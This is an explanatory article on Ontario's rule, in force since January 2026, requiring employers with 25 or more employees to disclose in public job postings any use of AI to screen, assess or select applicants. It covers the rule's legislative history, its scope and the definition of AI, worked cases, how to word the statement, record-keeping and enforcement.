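# Ontario's rule on disclosing AI use in job postings

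## What the rule says and how it became law

Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with 25 or more employees have had to disclose in public job postings any use of artificial intelligence (AI) to screen, assess or select applicants. The requirement is in section 8.4 of the Employment Standards Act, 2000 (ESA), which sets minimum terms of work, such as the minimum wage and vacation pay, for most employers in the province. Most of the ESA covers people who already have a job, but section 8.4 is in Part III.1, a newer part on job postings. In Law Times' *Latest employment law reform includes new disclosure rules for AI*, Toronto employment lawyer Marc Kitay called the amending act the first direct reference to AI in Ontario's employment legislation and thought it unlikely to be the last.

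AI appeals to employers largely because it helps them handle large numbers of applications. A résumé screener compares applications with the job's requirements and passes a shortlist to a recruiter. Other tools score tests, rank candidates, or analyse a recorded video interview and rate the applicant. Employment Hero, a company that sells human-resources software, warns that many hiring platforms now include automated tools by default, so an employer may be using one without having decided to.

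Section 8.4 is short because much of the rule is set out in a regulation. Ontario's Legislative Assembly often passes statutes that leave details for the government to "prescribe" later by regulation. Under the ESA, the Lieutenant Governor in Council makes the regulations, which in practice means the provincial cabinet, and cabinet can make or change one without another vote of the legislature. Legislators left cabinet to decide what counts as AI under section 8.4, what counts as a publicly advertised job posting, and which postings, if any, are exempt. Cabinet did so in O. Reg. 476/24 (the Regulation). This arrangement lets a government revise a technical definition quickly, but it also meant that the members who voted on the rule in 2024 could not know how much software it would cover.

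### The text of section 8.4

The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Bill 149, Working for Workers Four Act, 2024* (2024) created the duty in a single sentence. The duty applies to "every employer who advertises a publicly advertised job posting". Such a posting is, roughly, an external advertisement to the general public for a specific position. Section 8.1 extends "employer" to include prospective employers, because applicants are not yet employees.

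An employer that advertises a job has this duty only if it also "uses artificial intelligence to screen, assess or select applicants for the position". Any one of the three uses is enough, and neither the ESA nor the Regulation defines them. The words "for the position" tie the use of AI to the advertised job. If a company screens warehouse applications with AI but has a manager read every application to its legal department, then on the plain wording it must include a statement only in the warehouse postings.

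Section 8.4 requires disclosure only when an employer uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants. An employer that uses a chatbot to draft the advertisement, then handles the replies without AI, does not have to disclose it. South Asian Daily reported that companies must disclose whether AI plays a role in drafting job ads, but section 8.4 contains no such duty.

Section 8.4 requires only "a statement disclosing the use of the artificial intelligence". The employer need not name the tool, describe what it measures or offer the applicant an alternative. David Piccini, the labour minister who brought in the bill, later told job seekers, in remarks quoted by South Asian Daily, that they deserved to know "how your application is being judged". But an employer can comply by telling them that AI plays a part in the judging, without explaining how.

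Section 8.4 requires employers to put the statement in the posting. They may repeat it in an associated application form, but they don't have to. The phrase "any associated application form" appears in section 8.3, which bars requirements for Canadian experience, and the provision on keeping copies of postings uses nearly the same words, but section 8.4 does not include them. The website Canada Employment Human Rights Law says that employers must also put the statement in the form, which the text does not support.

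Subsection 8.4(2) lets cabinet exempt postings that meet "such criteria as may be prescribed". The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* (2024), in the version in force from 1 January 2026, prescribes no such criteria. It does use the matching power under the pay-disclosure rule to exempt postings for jobs that pay more than $200,000 a year. An employer recruiting a chief executive at $400,000 may therefore leave out the salary but must still disclose its use of AI. Employers with fewer than 25 employees are separately exempt from all of Part III.1.

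### From announcement to royal assent

The government announced its plan on 6 November 2023, eight days before it tabled the bill. *Ontario to Require Employers to Disclose Salary Ranges and AI Use* (Lecce, 2023) reproduces the announcement on the website of Stephen Lecce, a member of the provincial legislature. The government promised to make Ontario the first jurisdiction in Canada to require businesses to disclose AI use in hiring. It said that AI tools generate large amounts of personal data about applicants and may increasingly make decisions that affect people's lives, and it cited "growing concerns about the ethical, legal and privacy implications of AI". Adoption was still modest, with close to 7% of Ontario businesses planning to adopt AI over the following twelve months, according to the Statistics Canada figure in the announcement.

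Piccini, the minister, stated a more ambitious purpose, saying the government would act to protect workers' privacy and to stop "technological biases" from shutting them out of jobs. Lexpert's *Algorithm and Blues* compared these goals, and those of transparency and informed career decisions for workers, to the little that the bill contained on AI. The lawyers it featured, from the firm Nathanson, Schachter & Thompson, called the bill a "small step forward". Section 8.4 directly serves transparency, but it does not require anyone to test a tool for bias, and it does not limit what an employer or a software vendor may do with an applicant's data. Any reduction in bias or protection of privacy would come from what applicants and the public do with the information.

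Piccini introduced Bill 149, the Working for Workers Four Act, on 14 November 2023. Members debated it at second reading, the stage at which they vote on a bill's general principle, and sent it to the Standing Committee on Social Policy on 23 November. The committee held public hearings on 12 and 13 February 2024 and went through the bill clause by clause the next day. Jamie West, a member from the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP), objected to the pace because members had to file their amendments by 7 p.m. on the second day of hearings. Robin Martin replied for the government side that the bill had been public for months.

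West made the only attempt to change section 8.4 in committee, and the transcript of that day, the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Working for Workers Four Act, 2024* (2024), records the debate. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario had just told the committee that disclosure was not enough to address the risks. West moved to bar employers from using AI to screen a résumé without the applicant's permission. West argued that applicants did not know how a tool worked or where their data went, and that the tool could carry over biases from the data behind it. West wanted to restrict employers until there was "a decent definition of what AI means". The motion would have required consent for AI screening of résumés, but employers using AI to score tests and interviews would still have had only to disclose it.

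Natalie Pierre, speaking for the government side, opposed it on grounds of cost, because employers would have to obtain consent from each applicant, track it and perhaps keep records of it. Pierre then gave the debate's plainest account of the rule's purpose, "to provide information and awareness to applicants", and said employers would stay free to use the hiring tools they found helpful. Canadian courts may consider such remarks when a statute's wording is unclear, but they give them limited weight. The purpose Pierre described is much narrower than the one Piccini had announced three months earlier, and it fits the text better.

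John Fraser, a Liberal, sided with neither. Fraser thought consent would do little in practice, because an employer could simply pass over an applicant who refused. Fraser also criticized the bill's own protection, summing up its message to applicants as "Just be aware that we are using AI and there are no rules." Fraser wanted a law on what employers may do with applicants' data. Patrice Barnes replied for the government that employers had software to narrow down a hundred résumés well before the current wave of AI. Barnes said the government would keep working on regulation but did not think it appropriate yet.

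West's motion lost six votes to two, with Fraser abstaining. West and the other New Democrat present, Wayne Gates, thought the rule did too little, but they then joined the government members in voting for the section of the bill that created Part III.1. Nobody voted against it.

The wording of section 8.4 did not change between first reading and royal assent, according to the Legislative Assembly's printings of the bill. The committee reported the bill to the legislature without amendment on 20 February 2024, the legislature passed it at third reading on 19 March, and it received royal assent, the formal approval that makes a bill law, on 21 March. The bill's short title changed from the Working for Workers Four Act, 2023 to the Working for Workers Four Act, 2024.

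The bill left the start date of Part III.1 to a later proclamation, so the duty did not take effect at royal assent. It also left cabinet to define "artificial intelligence." When Piccini tabled the bill, the law firm Deeth Williams Wall pointed out that the definitions and any exceptions would have to wait for a regulation. An employer reading the new act in the spring of 2024 could not have worked out whether its applicant-tracking software was covered.

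### The consultation, the Regulation and the start date

Five months later, on 21 August 2024, Ontario's Ministry of Labour, Immigration, Training and Skills Development (the ministry), which enforces the ESA, posted a consultation paper on the province's Regulatory Registry asking the public for help with those gaps. Hicks Morley's *Ontario Government Launches Consultation on New Job Posting Rules Under the ESA* (2024) explained that the consultation covered both Bill 149's rules and further additions to Part III.1 that the government had by then proposed in Bill 190, the Working for Workers Five Act.

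According to L&E Global (2024), an alliance of employment law firms, the ministry asked for views on how to define "artificial intelligence", "publicly advertised job posting" and "interview", on the requirement to disclose AI use, on thresholds for the pay rule, and on the ban on asking for Canadian experience. It also asked whether to exempt businesses with fewer than 25 employees, but in L&E Global's summary that question applied to only one Bill 190 proposal, a duty to disclose whether a posting is for an existing vacancy.

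Cabinet made the Regulation on 28 November 2024, and the Government of Ontario filed it the next day. It exempts employers with fewer than 25 employees from every rule in Part III.1, including the AI rule. After the consultation, small employers therefore got a wider exemption than the one L&E Global had described. The Regulation also supplied the missing definition of AI, which is broad and depends on whether a system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions.

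The definition and the exemption were to take effect with the job-posting rules of the Working for Workers Four Act, which the government set to start on 1 January 2026. Employers had about thirteen months between the filing of the Regulation and the start of the duty, while applicants waited nearly 26 months from the government's announcement.

The AI rule, section 8.4, comes from Bill 149, the Working for Workers Four Act. The section was in the bill when Piccini tabled it in November 2023 and became law with the bill in March 2024. The commencement clause of the Regulation also links the definition of AI to the Four Act by name. Some law-firm pages mistakenly credit the rule to Bill 30, the Working for Workers Seven Act, which is a later act in the same series.

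Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ontario updates rules on job postings and more* (2024) lists five new rules in Part III.1, all with the same start date. Besides the AI statement, Bill 149 requires a posting to give the expected pay or a pay range, and forbids it from requiring Canadian experience. The Regulation limits the pay range to a spread of $50,000 a year. Bill 190 requires a posting to state whether it is for an existing vacancy, and requires an employer to tell applicants within 45 days of their last interview whether it has made a hiring decision.

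## Deciding whether a posting needs the statement

An employer needs the disclosure statement only if the job-posting rules in Part III.1 apply to it, it has at least 25 employees, the advertisement is a publicly advertised job posting, the employer's software is AI, and the employer uses that software to screen, assess or select applicants. Most employers can settle the first three conditions in a few minutes. The last two are harder because the definition of AI is broad and "screen", "assess" and "select" are undefined.

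Much of the practical detail comes from the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, a chapter in the ministry's online guide to the ESA. The guide gives the ministry's interpretation of the law, which a court could disagree with.

### Employers outside the rule

The provincial government does not have to follow the rule when it hires. The ESA binds the Crown, meaning the government as a legal person, but a separate regulation, the Government of Ontario's *When Work Deemed to Be Performed, Exemptions and Special Rules* (2001), exempts the Crown from every provision not on a list. The list includes the parts on minimum wage, vacation and leaves of absence, but not Part III.1. The exemption also covers Crown agencies and any authority, board, commission or corporation "all of whose members are appointed by the Crown". The word "all" keeps this last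 group fairly narrow. Voters elect city councils and school trustees, so a city or school board that ranks applicants with AI is not exempt on this ground.

The rule also doesn't cover federally regulated employers. Canada's constitution splits responsibility for labour law between the provinces and the federal Parliament, and section 3 of the Government of Ontario's *Employment Standards Act, 2000* (2000) excludes any employment relationship under Parliament's authority. The Government of Ontario's *Industries and jobs not covered under the Employment Standards Act* (2021) lists the main examples: airlines, banks, the federal civil service, post offices, radio and television stations, and railways and trucking companies that cross provincial borders. A bank in Toronto can therefore screen Ontario applicants with AI without having to disclose it under this rule, while an insurance brokerage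 there may have to.

Section 3 also excludes certain workers and whoever they work for in that role. These workers include police officers, students on placements approved by a college or university, and some business and information-technology consultants who charge at least $60 an hour. A police service advertising for constables would most likely not need the statement, but if it advertised for a civilian payroll clerk, it would have to follow the same rules as any other employer.

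### Counting to 25

Section 1 of the Regulation, the Government of Ontario's *Rules and Exemptions re Job Postings* (2024), exempts an employer with fewer than 25 employees on the day it puts up the posting. Commissioner Patricia Kosseim had argued against any exceptions in a letter to the ministry, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Consultation on Job Postings Rules in the Employment Standards Act, 2000* (2024). She wrote that openness matters most where people have little bargaining power, "such as when they are in need of a job". Cabinet still exempted small employers, although their applicants need a job just as much.

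The employer counts people, not full-time equivalents. In the ministry's guide, an employer with 20 part-time workers and five full-time workers has 25 employees and must comply. The employer also counts employees across all its Ontario locations. The owner of three sandwich shops with 12 workers in each has 36 employees, so a posting for a job at any one shop falls under the rule.

Employees on probation, on leave, on strike or working from home also count, as do those on short fixed-term contracts. A laid-off worker counts until the employment relationship ends. Genuine independent contractors do not count because they are not employees.

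Only the number of employees on the day of posting matters, so an employer can need the statement for one advertisement and not for another. A garden centre with 15 employees in February and 40 in May could advertise for a cashier in February without the statement but need it to advertise the same job in May. A new company recruiting its first 200 workers has no employees on the day it posts, so the wording of the Regulation exempts it, unless the law treats it and an existing business as one employer.

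The ESA treats an employer and another person as one employer where they carry on "associated or related activities or businesses". Suppose a restaurateur runs two restaurants through two companies, with 15 employees in each. If the businesses are related, the employer has 30 employees and cannot avoid the rule by counting each company's staff separately. Whether they are related depends on the facts, and common ownership alone may not decide it. Related companies are also jointly liable for each other's breaches of the ESA.

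Workers from a temporary help agency count as the agency's employees, not as employees of the business where they are placed. A warehouse with 15 employees of its own and 40 agency workers is therefore exempt. The agency is not exempt, even if only ten people work in its office, because it must also count the 40 workers. When a headhunter fills a permanent job for a client, the client is the prospective employer, so the size of the client's workforce matters.

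In its guide, the ministry counts employees in Ontario for employers with several locations and for related employers. The Regulation is less clear, because it refers only to an employer that "employs fewer than 25 employees" and does not mention where they work. An American company with ten people in Ottawa and 5,000 outside Ontario would probably be exempt under the ministry's approach, but the Regulation's wording leaves room to argue otherwise.

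### Which advertisements count

A publicly advertised job posting is an external posting that an employer, or someone acting for it, advertises to the general public "in any manner", so a manager's post on social media can qualify, as can a listing on a job board.

Signs and recruitment campaigns fall outside the definition if they do not advertise a specific position, which the ministry explains as a defined function that someone performs for the employer. The ministry's example of an excluded advertisement is one that says only "we are hiring" or "we are always looking for talent". The exclusion would not apply to a restaurant window sign that says "line cook wanted", because it names a position. A restaurant that hires from a window sign is unlikely to run the replies through AI, but a chain whose sign has a code linking to an online application might well do so.

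The rule excludes an internal posting only if the employer restricts the job to existing employees. If outsiders can apply, the posting is public, even if the employer expects to promote someone from within.

The Regulation also excludes jobs outside Ontario, wherever the employer has its head office. A Toronto company advertising for a salesperson in Halifax does not need the statement, but a Calgary company hiring someone to work from home in Toronto does if it meets the other conditions. If a job involves work both inside and outside Ontario, the posting can need the statement only if the outside work is a continuation of the work in Ontario. An Ottawa technician's occasional repair work in Quebec is a fairly clear example of such a continuation. A posting for remote work "anywhere in Canada" is harder to classify, because the exclusion applies to work that "is to be" done outside Ontario,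 and an employer willing to hire an Ontarian can't be sure where the work will be done until it has chosen someone.

Lawyers generally welcomed this part of the Regulation. In HR Reporter's *Ontario clarifies job posting rules with new guidelines*, Joseph Cohen-Lyons of Norton Rose Fulbright said it gave "much-needed and welcome clarity" about the scope of the rules.

The start date now matters mainly for old advertisements. According to the guide, the posting rules generally apply to anything posted on or after 1 January 2026. An employer that posted an advertisement in December 2025 and left it up did not have to add the statement in the new year.

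### Whether the software is AI

Under the Regulation, AI is any machine-based system that has an objective, stated or unstated, and "infers from the input it receives in order to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. A score beside an applicant's name would seem to qualify as such an output. Whether the system that produced it counts as AI then depends almost entirely on whether it "infers" the score from its input.

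Cabinet took this definition from Bill 194, a bill on cyber security and AI in the public sector that the government introduced in May 2024. The ministry proposed using the bill's definition as a basis in its August 2024 consultation paper, and the final text is identical to the wording the ministry quoted from the bill. Kosseim supported this because employers and residents would then find the same definition of AI across Ontario's laws. Bill 194 drew on the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, which many governments have used as a model. OECD members approved the current version in November 2023 (OECD, 2024).

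Ontario's definition of AI differs from the OECD's. Kosseim's letter reproduces the OECD text in a footnote and marks "substantive differences" between the two. In the OECD's definition, a system infers "how to generate outputs", while in Ontario's it infers "in order to generate" them. Ontario also omits the OECD's closing sentence, which states that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment.

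The missing sentence probably changes little. It describes how AI systems differ but sets no minimum, so a model trained once and never updated can count as AI under either text.

Ontario's change to the OECD's phrase "how to generate outputs" may matter more. OECD's *What is AI?*, a post on its AI policy website, explains that inferring "how to generate outputs" also covers the stage when someone builds the system and derives a model from data. A résumé-ranking model fits this well, because its scoring method is derived from past examples and nobody sets the number of points for a particular career history. Ontario's version does not say what the system must infer. It could be a clumsy paraphrase of the OECD's, or a wider test that a program meets whenever it draws some conclusion from an application.

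This matters in practice for fixed rules. Suppose an online form asks whether the applicant has a forklift licence and rejects everyone who answers no. The employer wrote the rule, and the program only compares each answer with it. If that were inference, a spreadsheet formula would be AI too, and the word "infers" would exclude hardly anything. A filter that discards every résumé without the word "forklift" works in much the same way.

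But there is a respectable argument that human-written rules do not take a program outside the definition. The OECD post counts as AI some systems that people build by hand from explicit rules, which engineers call symbolic or knowledge-based AI. Its examples include a driving system with the rule that it must stop if the light is red, and Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, but it found good moves by reasoning about where each one might lead.

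The Deep Blue example also suggests a limit on what counts as AI, because Deep Blue had to reason from the rules of chess to a move, while the forklift question only requires checking one answer. The better reading is that a single yes/no rule or a literal keyword match is not AI. The case for calling a program AI gets stronger as it combines many rules to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down in advance. A keyword filter that uses a trained language model to recognize that "reach truck operator" means roughly the same thing as "forklift operator" is AI on any reading, even if the vendor still calls it a keyword filter.

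The ministry has not committed to fixed rules. Its guide says that the definition includes systems "ranging from simple to complex" and that the answer in each case will depend on the specific facts. The same phrase appears in the OECD post, which describes a continuum with no clear line between AI and other software. The post adds that lawmakers may need further criteria to narrow the definition for a particular setting, but cabinet added none for hiring. Alexander Steele, a lawyer at McCarthy, told HR Reporter that employers were already asking what the definition meant and that "it seems extremely broad". His complaint is fair, because an employer with an older applicant-tracking system may have to ask the vendor how a feature works before it can consider the legal question.

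### Whether the employer uses it to screen, assess or select

Many AI programs play no part in judging applicants, such as those that turn a scanned résumé into searchable text. According to the OECD post, these programs use textbook AI methods, although the public has largely stopped thinking of them as AI. An employer that uses one only to make résumés readable has not screened anyone with it.

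In their ordinary sense, the words "screen, assess or select" cover tools that filter, rank, score or recommend applicants, even where a human makes the final decision. Nothing in section 8.4 limits the duty to decisions that AI makes alone or to tools that largely determine the outcome. If a recruiter chooses from the 20 highest-ranked résumés out of 600 without reading the rest, the software has played a large part in rejecting the other 580 applicants.

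The Regulation's definition of "interview" offers some further help. It defines an interview as a meeting at which someone asks questions "to assess the applicant's suitability for the position", and it excludes "preliminary screening before the selection of applicants" for such a meeting. The ministry's guide describes preliminary screening as generally an early step that filters the pool, such as a phone call to check that someone meets the minimum qualifications. On this reading, screening means removing people from the pool, assessing means judging their suitability, and selecting can mean choosing whom to interview as well as whom to hire. Cabinet wrote the definition for a different duty, so it is only a clue, but it suggests that an employer cannot avoid the rule by using AI only at the start of the process.

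The rule is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A manager who pastes five applications into one and asks which candidate looks strongest has used AI to assess them. If the manager asks only for a half-page summary of each, the chatbot has not filtered, ranked, scored or recommended anyone. But each summary includes only some parts of a candidate's career, and a manager who never opens the originals is relying on that selection. A summary looks more like part of an assessment the more it replaces reading the application.

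The duty is also limited to AI used on "applicants." AI that decides who sees an advertisement, or that searches professional profiles for people to invite, is used on people who have not applied, so the duty does not seem to extend to targeted advertising.

An employer may also decide to use AI after it has posted a job. For example, it may plan to read every application, then receive 900 in a weekend and switch on the ranking feature in its software. Section 8.4 makes no allowance for a late decision, so an employer that might want the feature has to consider it before advertising. If the posting is still up, the safe course is to add the statement before using the tool. If the posting has come down, the employer can no longer tell applicants in the way the section requires, and neither the ESA nor the guide explains what it should do then.

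### Eight worked cases

In each case below, the employer has at least 25 employees and the job posting is publicly advertised. A case is "settled" if the wording of the law or the ministry's guide gives a clear answer, and "arguable" if a careful lawyer could defend either answer.

| What the employer does | Statement needed? | Settled or arguable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model ranks résumés, and a recruiter reads the top 20 | Yes | Settled | The model infers a ranking, and the employer screens with it even though a person decides |
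| A form rejects anyone who answers "no" to a fixed question about a licence | Probably not | Arguable | The form screens applicants, but it probably does not infer anything |
| A filter uses a language model to find résumés with skills similar to those in the advertisement | Yes | Settled | The model infers which skills are similar, and the filter screens on the result |
| A chatbot summarizes each application for the hiring manager | Probably, if the manager relies on the summaries | Arguable | The chatbot is AI, but a neutral summary may not amount to an assessment |
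| An AI assistant books interviews with people whom a recruiter has already chosen | No | Settled | Booking a time does not screen, assess or select anyone |
| A chatbot drafts the advertisement, and people handle the replies without AI | No | Settled | The employer does not use AI on applicants |
| An outside recruiter scores applicants with its own AI tool | Yes | Settled | Under the ministry's guide, the duty applies equally when a third party does the screening, and the employer remains responsible for the posting |
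| An AI tool searches online profiles and invites people to apply | Probably not | Arguable | The people are not yet applicants, but the answer changes if the tool also scores them once they apply |

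## Writing the statement, keeping records and enforcement

An employer that must disclose its AI use can satisfy the law with one sentence. According to the Government of Ontario's guide to the ESA, employers need only state that they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They don't have to describe the AI system or how they use it in detail. A court could ask for more, but it probably wouldn't, because section 8.4 requires only a statement "disclosing the use" of AI.

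The statement "We use AI in our hiring process" is too vague, because it could mean that a chatbot drafted the advertisement or that software books the interviews, and neither use triggers the duty. Copying the rule's words, "screen, assess or select", avoids this ambiguity.

Employers did not have this advice while they were preparing for the rule. SpringLaw, the employment law firm behind the Canada Employment Human Rights Law page, wrote in November 2025 that there was no official guidance yet on exact wording. A month later, the law firm Fasken still expected more guidance close to the start date (*What Ontario Employers Need to Know About Job Posting Obligations for 2026*). The ministry announced a "new chapter" of its guide only after the rules took effect, in a notice that the Brockville Chamber, a local business association, reprinted as *New requirements for publicly advertised job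 postings*. The notice is undated, but the chapter was online by 17 March 2026.

In February 2026, the law firm Osler wrote that the ministry had given no guidance on how much detail the statement needs. The chapter contradicts this, probably because the ministry published it after Osler wrote, or so shortly before that Osler had not seen it. Employers can now rely on the chapter for the ministry's view.

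### Three ways to word the statement

A minimal statement repeats the ESA's wording and applies it to the job: "We use artificial intelligence to screen, assess or select applicants for this position." This closely follows the ministry's formula and stays true if the employer switches ranking tools. SpringLaw supports keeping the statement short because the duty is one of "disclosure, not a full technical report".

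Applicants can't tell from the required statement alone whether software sorts their résumés or scores their video interviews, or whether a person checks the result. Some will ask, so SpringLaw advises employers to train staff to answer questions about AI. Griffiths and Waltman, in *Canada*, a bulletin from the law firm Littler, also recommend training recruiters on the disclosure duty.

A blanket statement covers the whole company, with wording such as "Our company uses artificial intelligence to screen, assess or select job applicants." The employer adds it to a template so that it appears in every posting. Some law-firm checklists include advice consistent with this approach. Hicks Morley's *New Year, New Rules* (2025) suggests updating templates to include the use of AI, and SpringLaw suggests adding disclosure lines to every posting. A blanket statement also protects an employer that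 overlooks an AI feature in its software, or that switches on AI ranking only after 900 applications arrive.

The blanket statement is accurate if the same system ranks every applicant for every job. If a company screens warehouse applications with AI but has a manager read every application to its legal department, the statement is false in the legal posting. This does not breach section 8.4, which requires employers to disclose AI use but does not forbid unnecessary disclosure. The false statement may still be an offence, because the ESA makes it an offence to provide "false or misleading information under the ESA". An employer could argue that a statement the ESA never required is not information "under" it, but would gain little by testing that argument.

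SpringLaw tells employers to tailor its sample wording to the tools they actually use, which is in tension with its advice to add a line to every posting. *Changes to Ontario Job Posting Requirements*, an article by the law firm Blaney McMurtry reposted by HR Insider, advises keeping disclosures accurate and current as the use of AI changes.

The ministry's minimum is a statement that the employer uses AI, so "may use" is a poor fit for an employer that does use it. The phrase leaves applicants unsure whether AI is used. Some employers may be tempted by it because it is almost impossible to prove false.

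A fuller statement describes what the tool does, when the employer uses it and what role a person plays: "Before choosing whom to interview, we use artificial intelligence to rank résumés against the requirements in this posting. A recruiter reads every application and makes the decision." All three of SpringLaw's samples describe a task and a human role. One discloses AI screening for keywords and minimum qualifications and adds, "Recruiters review all results."

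This version tells applicants the most, but it also contains the most claims that could be wrong. If the recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked résumés, the second sentence of the example is untrue. SpringLaw's phrase "A human decides who moves forward" would be literally true in that case, but applicants could take it to mean that someone had read their résumés. A detailed statement can also be incomplete, for example if an employer discloses that it uses AI to rank résumés but not that it also uses AI to score video interviews.

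For most employers, the safest choice is the bare statement, added only to postings for which it is true. An employer that knows its tools well can add a sentence or two of detail after the statement, which still covers any use the detail omits. Putting the same statement on every posting makes sense where hiring works the same way across the company.

### What section 8.4 does not require

Employers that do not use AI on applicants can leave the subject out of their postings. Section 8.4 applies only to an employer "who uses artificial intelligence", and the ministry writes of the employer's use, "if any". Commentators often blur this by writing that employers must disclose "whether" they use AI, as Canadian HR Reporter's *Hiring across Canada?* (2026) did in late November. The confusion may come from the neighbouring rule on vacancies, which requires employers to state whether or not a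 vacancy exists.

Employers that do not use AI to screen applicants may still say so. Laurie Mezger, a manager at the YMCA of the National Capital Region, told HR Reporter that the organization tells applicants in its postings that it reviews résumés manually and does not scan them with AI. Applicants may welcome such a statement, but the employer then has to make sure it stays true when software is updated.

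SpringLaw also tells employers to put the statement in the application form, although section 8.4 mentions only the posting. The ministry treats relevant information on a linked website, or in a document included with the posting, as part of the posting, so a statement on a linked careers page or application form might satisfy the duty. But neither the ESA nor the Regulation contains this rule, and an applicant may never follow the link, so the employer should put the statement in the posting itself. It should also check that linked pages do not contradict the statement, for example with an old promise that people review every application without AI.

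### Recruiters, job boards and software vendors

According to the ministry's guide, an employer that advertises through a third party, or on a third party's website, must still make sure that the posting follows the rules. The same applies if a recruiting firm screens applicants on its behalf. Before the advertisement goes up, an employer should therefore ask its recruiter whether it uses AI on applicants and at what stage. The employer can also require the recruiter by contract to give notice before adding an AI tool.

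Job boards must let users report fraudulent postings and must display a policy on how they handle those postings. They do not have to check whether an employer included an AI statement. If a board cuts the disclosure from an advertisement, the employer is still responsible for the omission, so it should check the published version.

Some job boards also sort or label applicants for the employer. A recruiter who opens only the applications that the board's AI marks as strong matches is probably using AI to screen, even if the employer bought no screening software.

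SpringLaw's compliance checklist begins with an inventory of any software that ranks, filters or scores candidates. The employer then writes down in plain English whether each tool screens, assesses or selects candidates. A useful inventory covers every step from application to job offer and includes chatbots that recruiters and managers use on their own, which a list of purchased software would miss. For each tool, the employer needs to know which jobs it affects, whether the AI features are on, and who can change the settings.

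The inventory goes out of date when a vendor adds a feature. Employers can ask vendors for written notice before new AI features launch, and they can keep those features off until someone decides whether to use them. Employers can catch many of the changes these steps miss by quickly checking the settings before each posting.

Posting templates also need checking, because a wrong line in a template can be repeated in every posting made from it. Folks, a Canadian company that sells human-resources software, made a similar point about employee entitlements, telling Canadian HR Reporter that automation can copy a single wrong setting hundreds of times.

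### What to keep

The ESA requires an employer to keep a copy of every publicly advertised job posting, and of any associated application form, for three years after the public loses access to the posting. This applies whether or not the employer uses AI. The employer may arrange for someone else, such as a recruiter, to keep the copies.

According to the ministry's guide, an employer that revises a posting while it is up must keep each version that the public could see. It must also keep copies of linked sources that contain relevant information, because the ministry considers them part of the posting.

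Suppose an employer posts an advertisement on 2 March 2026, adds an AI statement on 16 March and takes the advertisement down on 30 April. It must keep both versions, the application form and any relevant linked page until 30 April 2029. The three years start only when the advertisement comes down, even if it has been up for two years. The employer needs a copy of the published page, such as a dated PDF or screenshot, because the page behind a saved link may change. The copy would also show if a job board had cut the text.

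These rules do not require an employer to keep the scores its AI gave to applicants or a record of which features were on. The retained posting can prove that the statement was missing, but not that the employer needed one. An employer that dates each change to its inventory will find it much easier to explain why one posting had the statement and another did not.

### Enforcement

The ministry invites tips about job postings by email. It asks for the employer's name and contact details, the business's physical address, and a link to or copy of the posting. Staff then review the tip. The ministry also investigates complaints and inspects payroll records and workplace practices, according to the Government of Ontario's *Role of the ministry*.

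An applicant can probably file a formal complaint as well. The broader meaning of "employer" in Part III.1, which includes prospective employers, also applies to the ESA's complaint and prosecution provisions. Hicks Morley notes that individuals cannot file complaints about job boards' duties on fraud, but it mentions no such restriction for employers' duties.

The AI rule is harder to enforce than the other posting rules. Anyone who reads an advertisement can see that the pay range is missing, but a missing AI statement is a breach only if the employer uses AI on applicants. A copy of the posting is not evidence of that use, and the people most likely to know about it are the employer's own recruiters and vendors.

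If an employment standards officer does find a breach, the ministry has three main tools.

| Tool | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Compliance order | The employer must stop the breach, with no payment |
| Notice of contravention | A fixed penalty, which starts at $250 |
| Prosecution of an individual | A fine of up to $100,000, up to 12 months in jail, or both |
| Prosecution of a corporation | A fine of up to $100,000 for a first conviction, $250,000 for a second and $500,000 for any later one |

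Officers can choose whether to issue a notice of contravention, but not the amount of the penalty. HR Insider's *Administrative Monetary Penalties for ESA Violations* lists $250 for a first breach, $500 for a second within three years, and $1,000 for a third or later one. The Government of Ontario's *Ontario Regulation 289/01*, a chapter of the ministry's policy manual that predates Part III.1, lists $750 for the third. The penalty rises only for repeated breaches of the same provision, so an employer that omits a pay range one year and an AI statement the next would pay the lowest amount each time.

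In HR Insider's table, the penalty for most breaches is multiplied by the number of employees affected. Job applicants probably don't count, since Part III.1 widens the meaning of "employer" but not of "employee". If they did, a $250 penalty would become $150,000 for a posting with 600 applicants. The ministry may also publish the employer's name, and it can prosecute even after issuing a notice.

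The $250 penalty is less than a large company would pay to ask a lawyer about the statement. Cabinet sets much higher penalties for some other breaches. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 289/01* sets a penalty of $15,000 for breaking certain licensing rules for temporary help agencies and recruiters.

Prosecution could, in theory, lead to far heavier penalties. The maximum fine for an individual doubled from $50,000 to $100,000 in October 2024. A corporation's maximum fine rises if it has earlier convictions for any offence under the ESA, so a company already convicted over unpaid wages could be fined up to $250,000 for a missing AI statement. Disobeying an order or keeping false records is also an offence.

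Osler thought aggressive enforcement unlikely as a first step, but Williams HR Law's *Ontario's New Job Posting and Hiring Transparency Rules* (January 2026) warned that gaps in compliance were now more likely to carry risk. The two views are compatible, because an employer can face a modest risk of an order or a small penalty with little chance of a trial.

Osler's prediction fits the public record so far. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no order, inspection campaign or conviction under Part III.1. This is weak evidence that the ministry has done nothing, since compliance orders and $250 penalties rarely make the news, and convictions and labour board decisions can also go unreported. But employers still have no publicized case to guide or deter them.

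## Whether the rule informs and protects applicants

Section 8.4 guarantees applicants only one sentence about AI, even if every employer complies. Critics told the legislature in early 2024 that this would give people little information and even less protection. Job postings in 2026 show that many employers responded to the rule, but whether applicants benefited is much harder to establish.

### What critics told the legislature

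According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's summary of a submission on Bill 149 by Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, Scassa warned that an employer could easily comply by putting a general statement in all its postings that it might use AI, without explaining when or how. According to the University of Ottawa, Scassa also drew attention to bias in hiring tools and recommended specific amendments.

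Scassa was largely right about the law, since the ministry accepts a one-sentence disclosure without details and section 8.4 does not stop an employer from repeating the same sentence in every posting.

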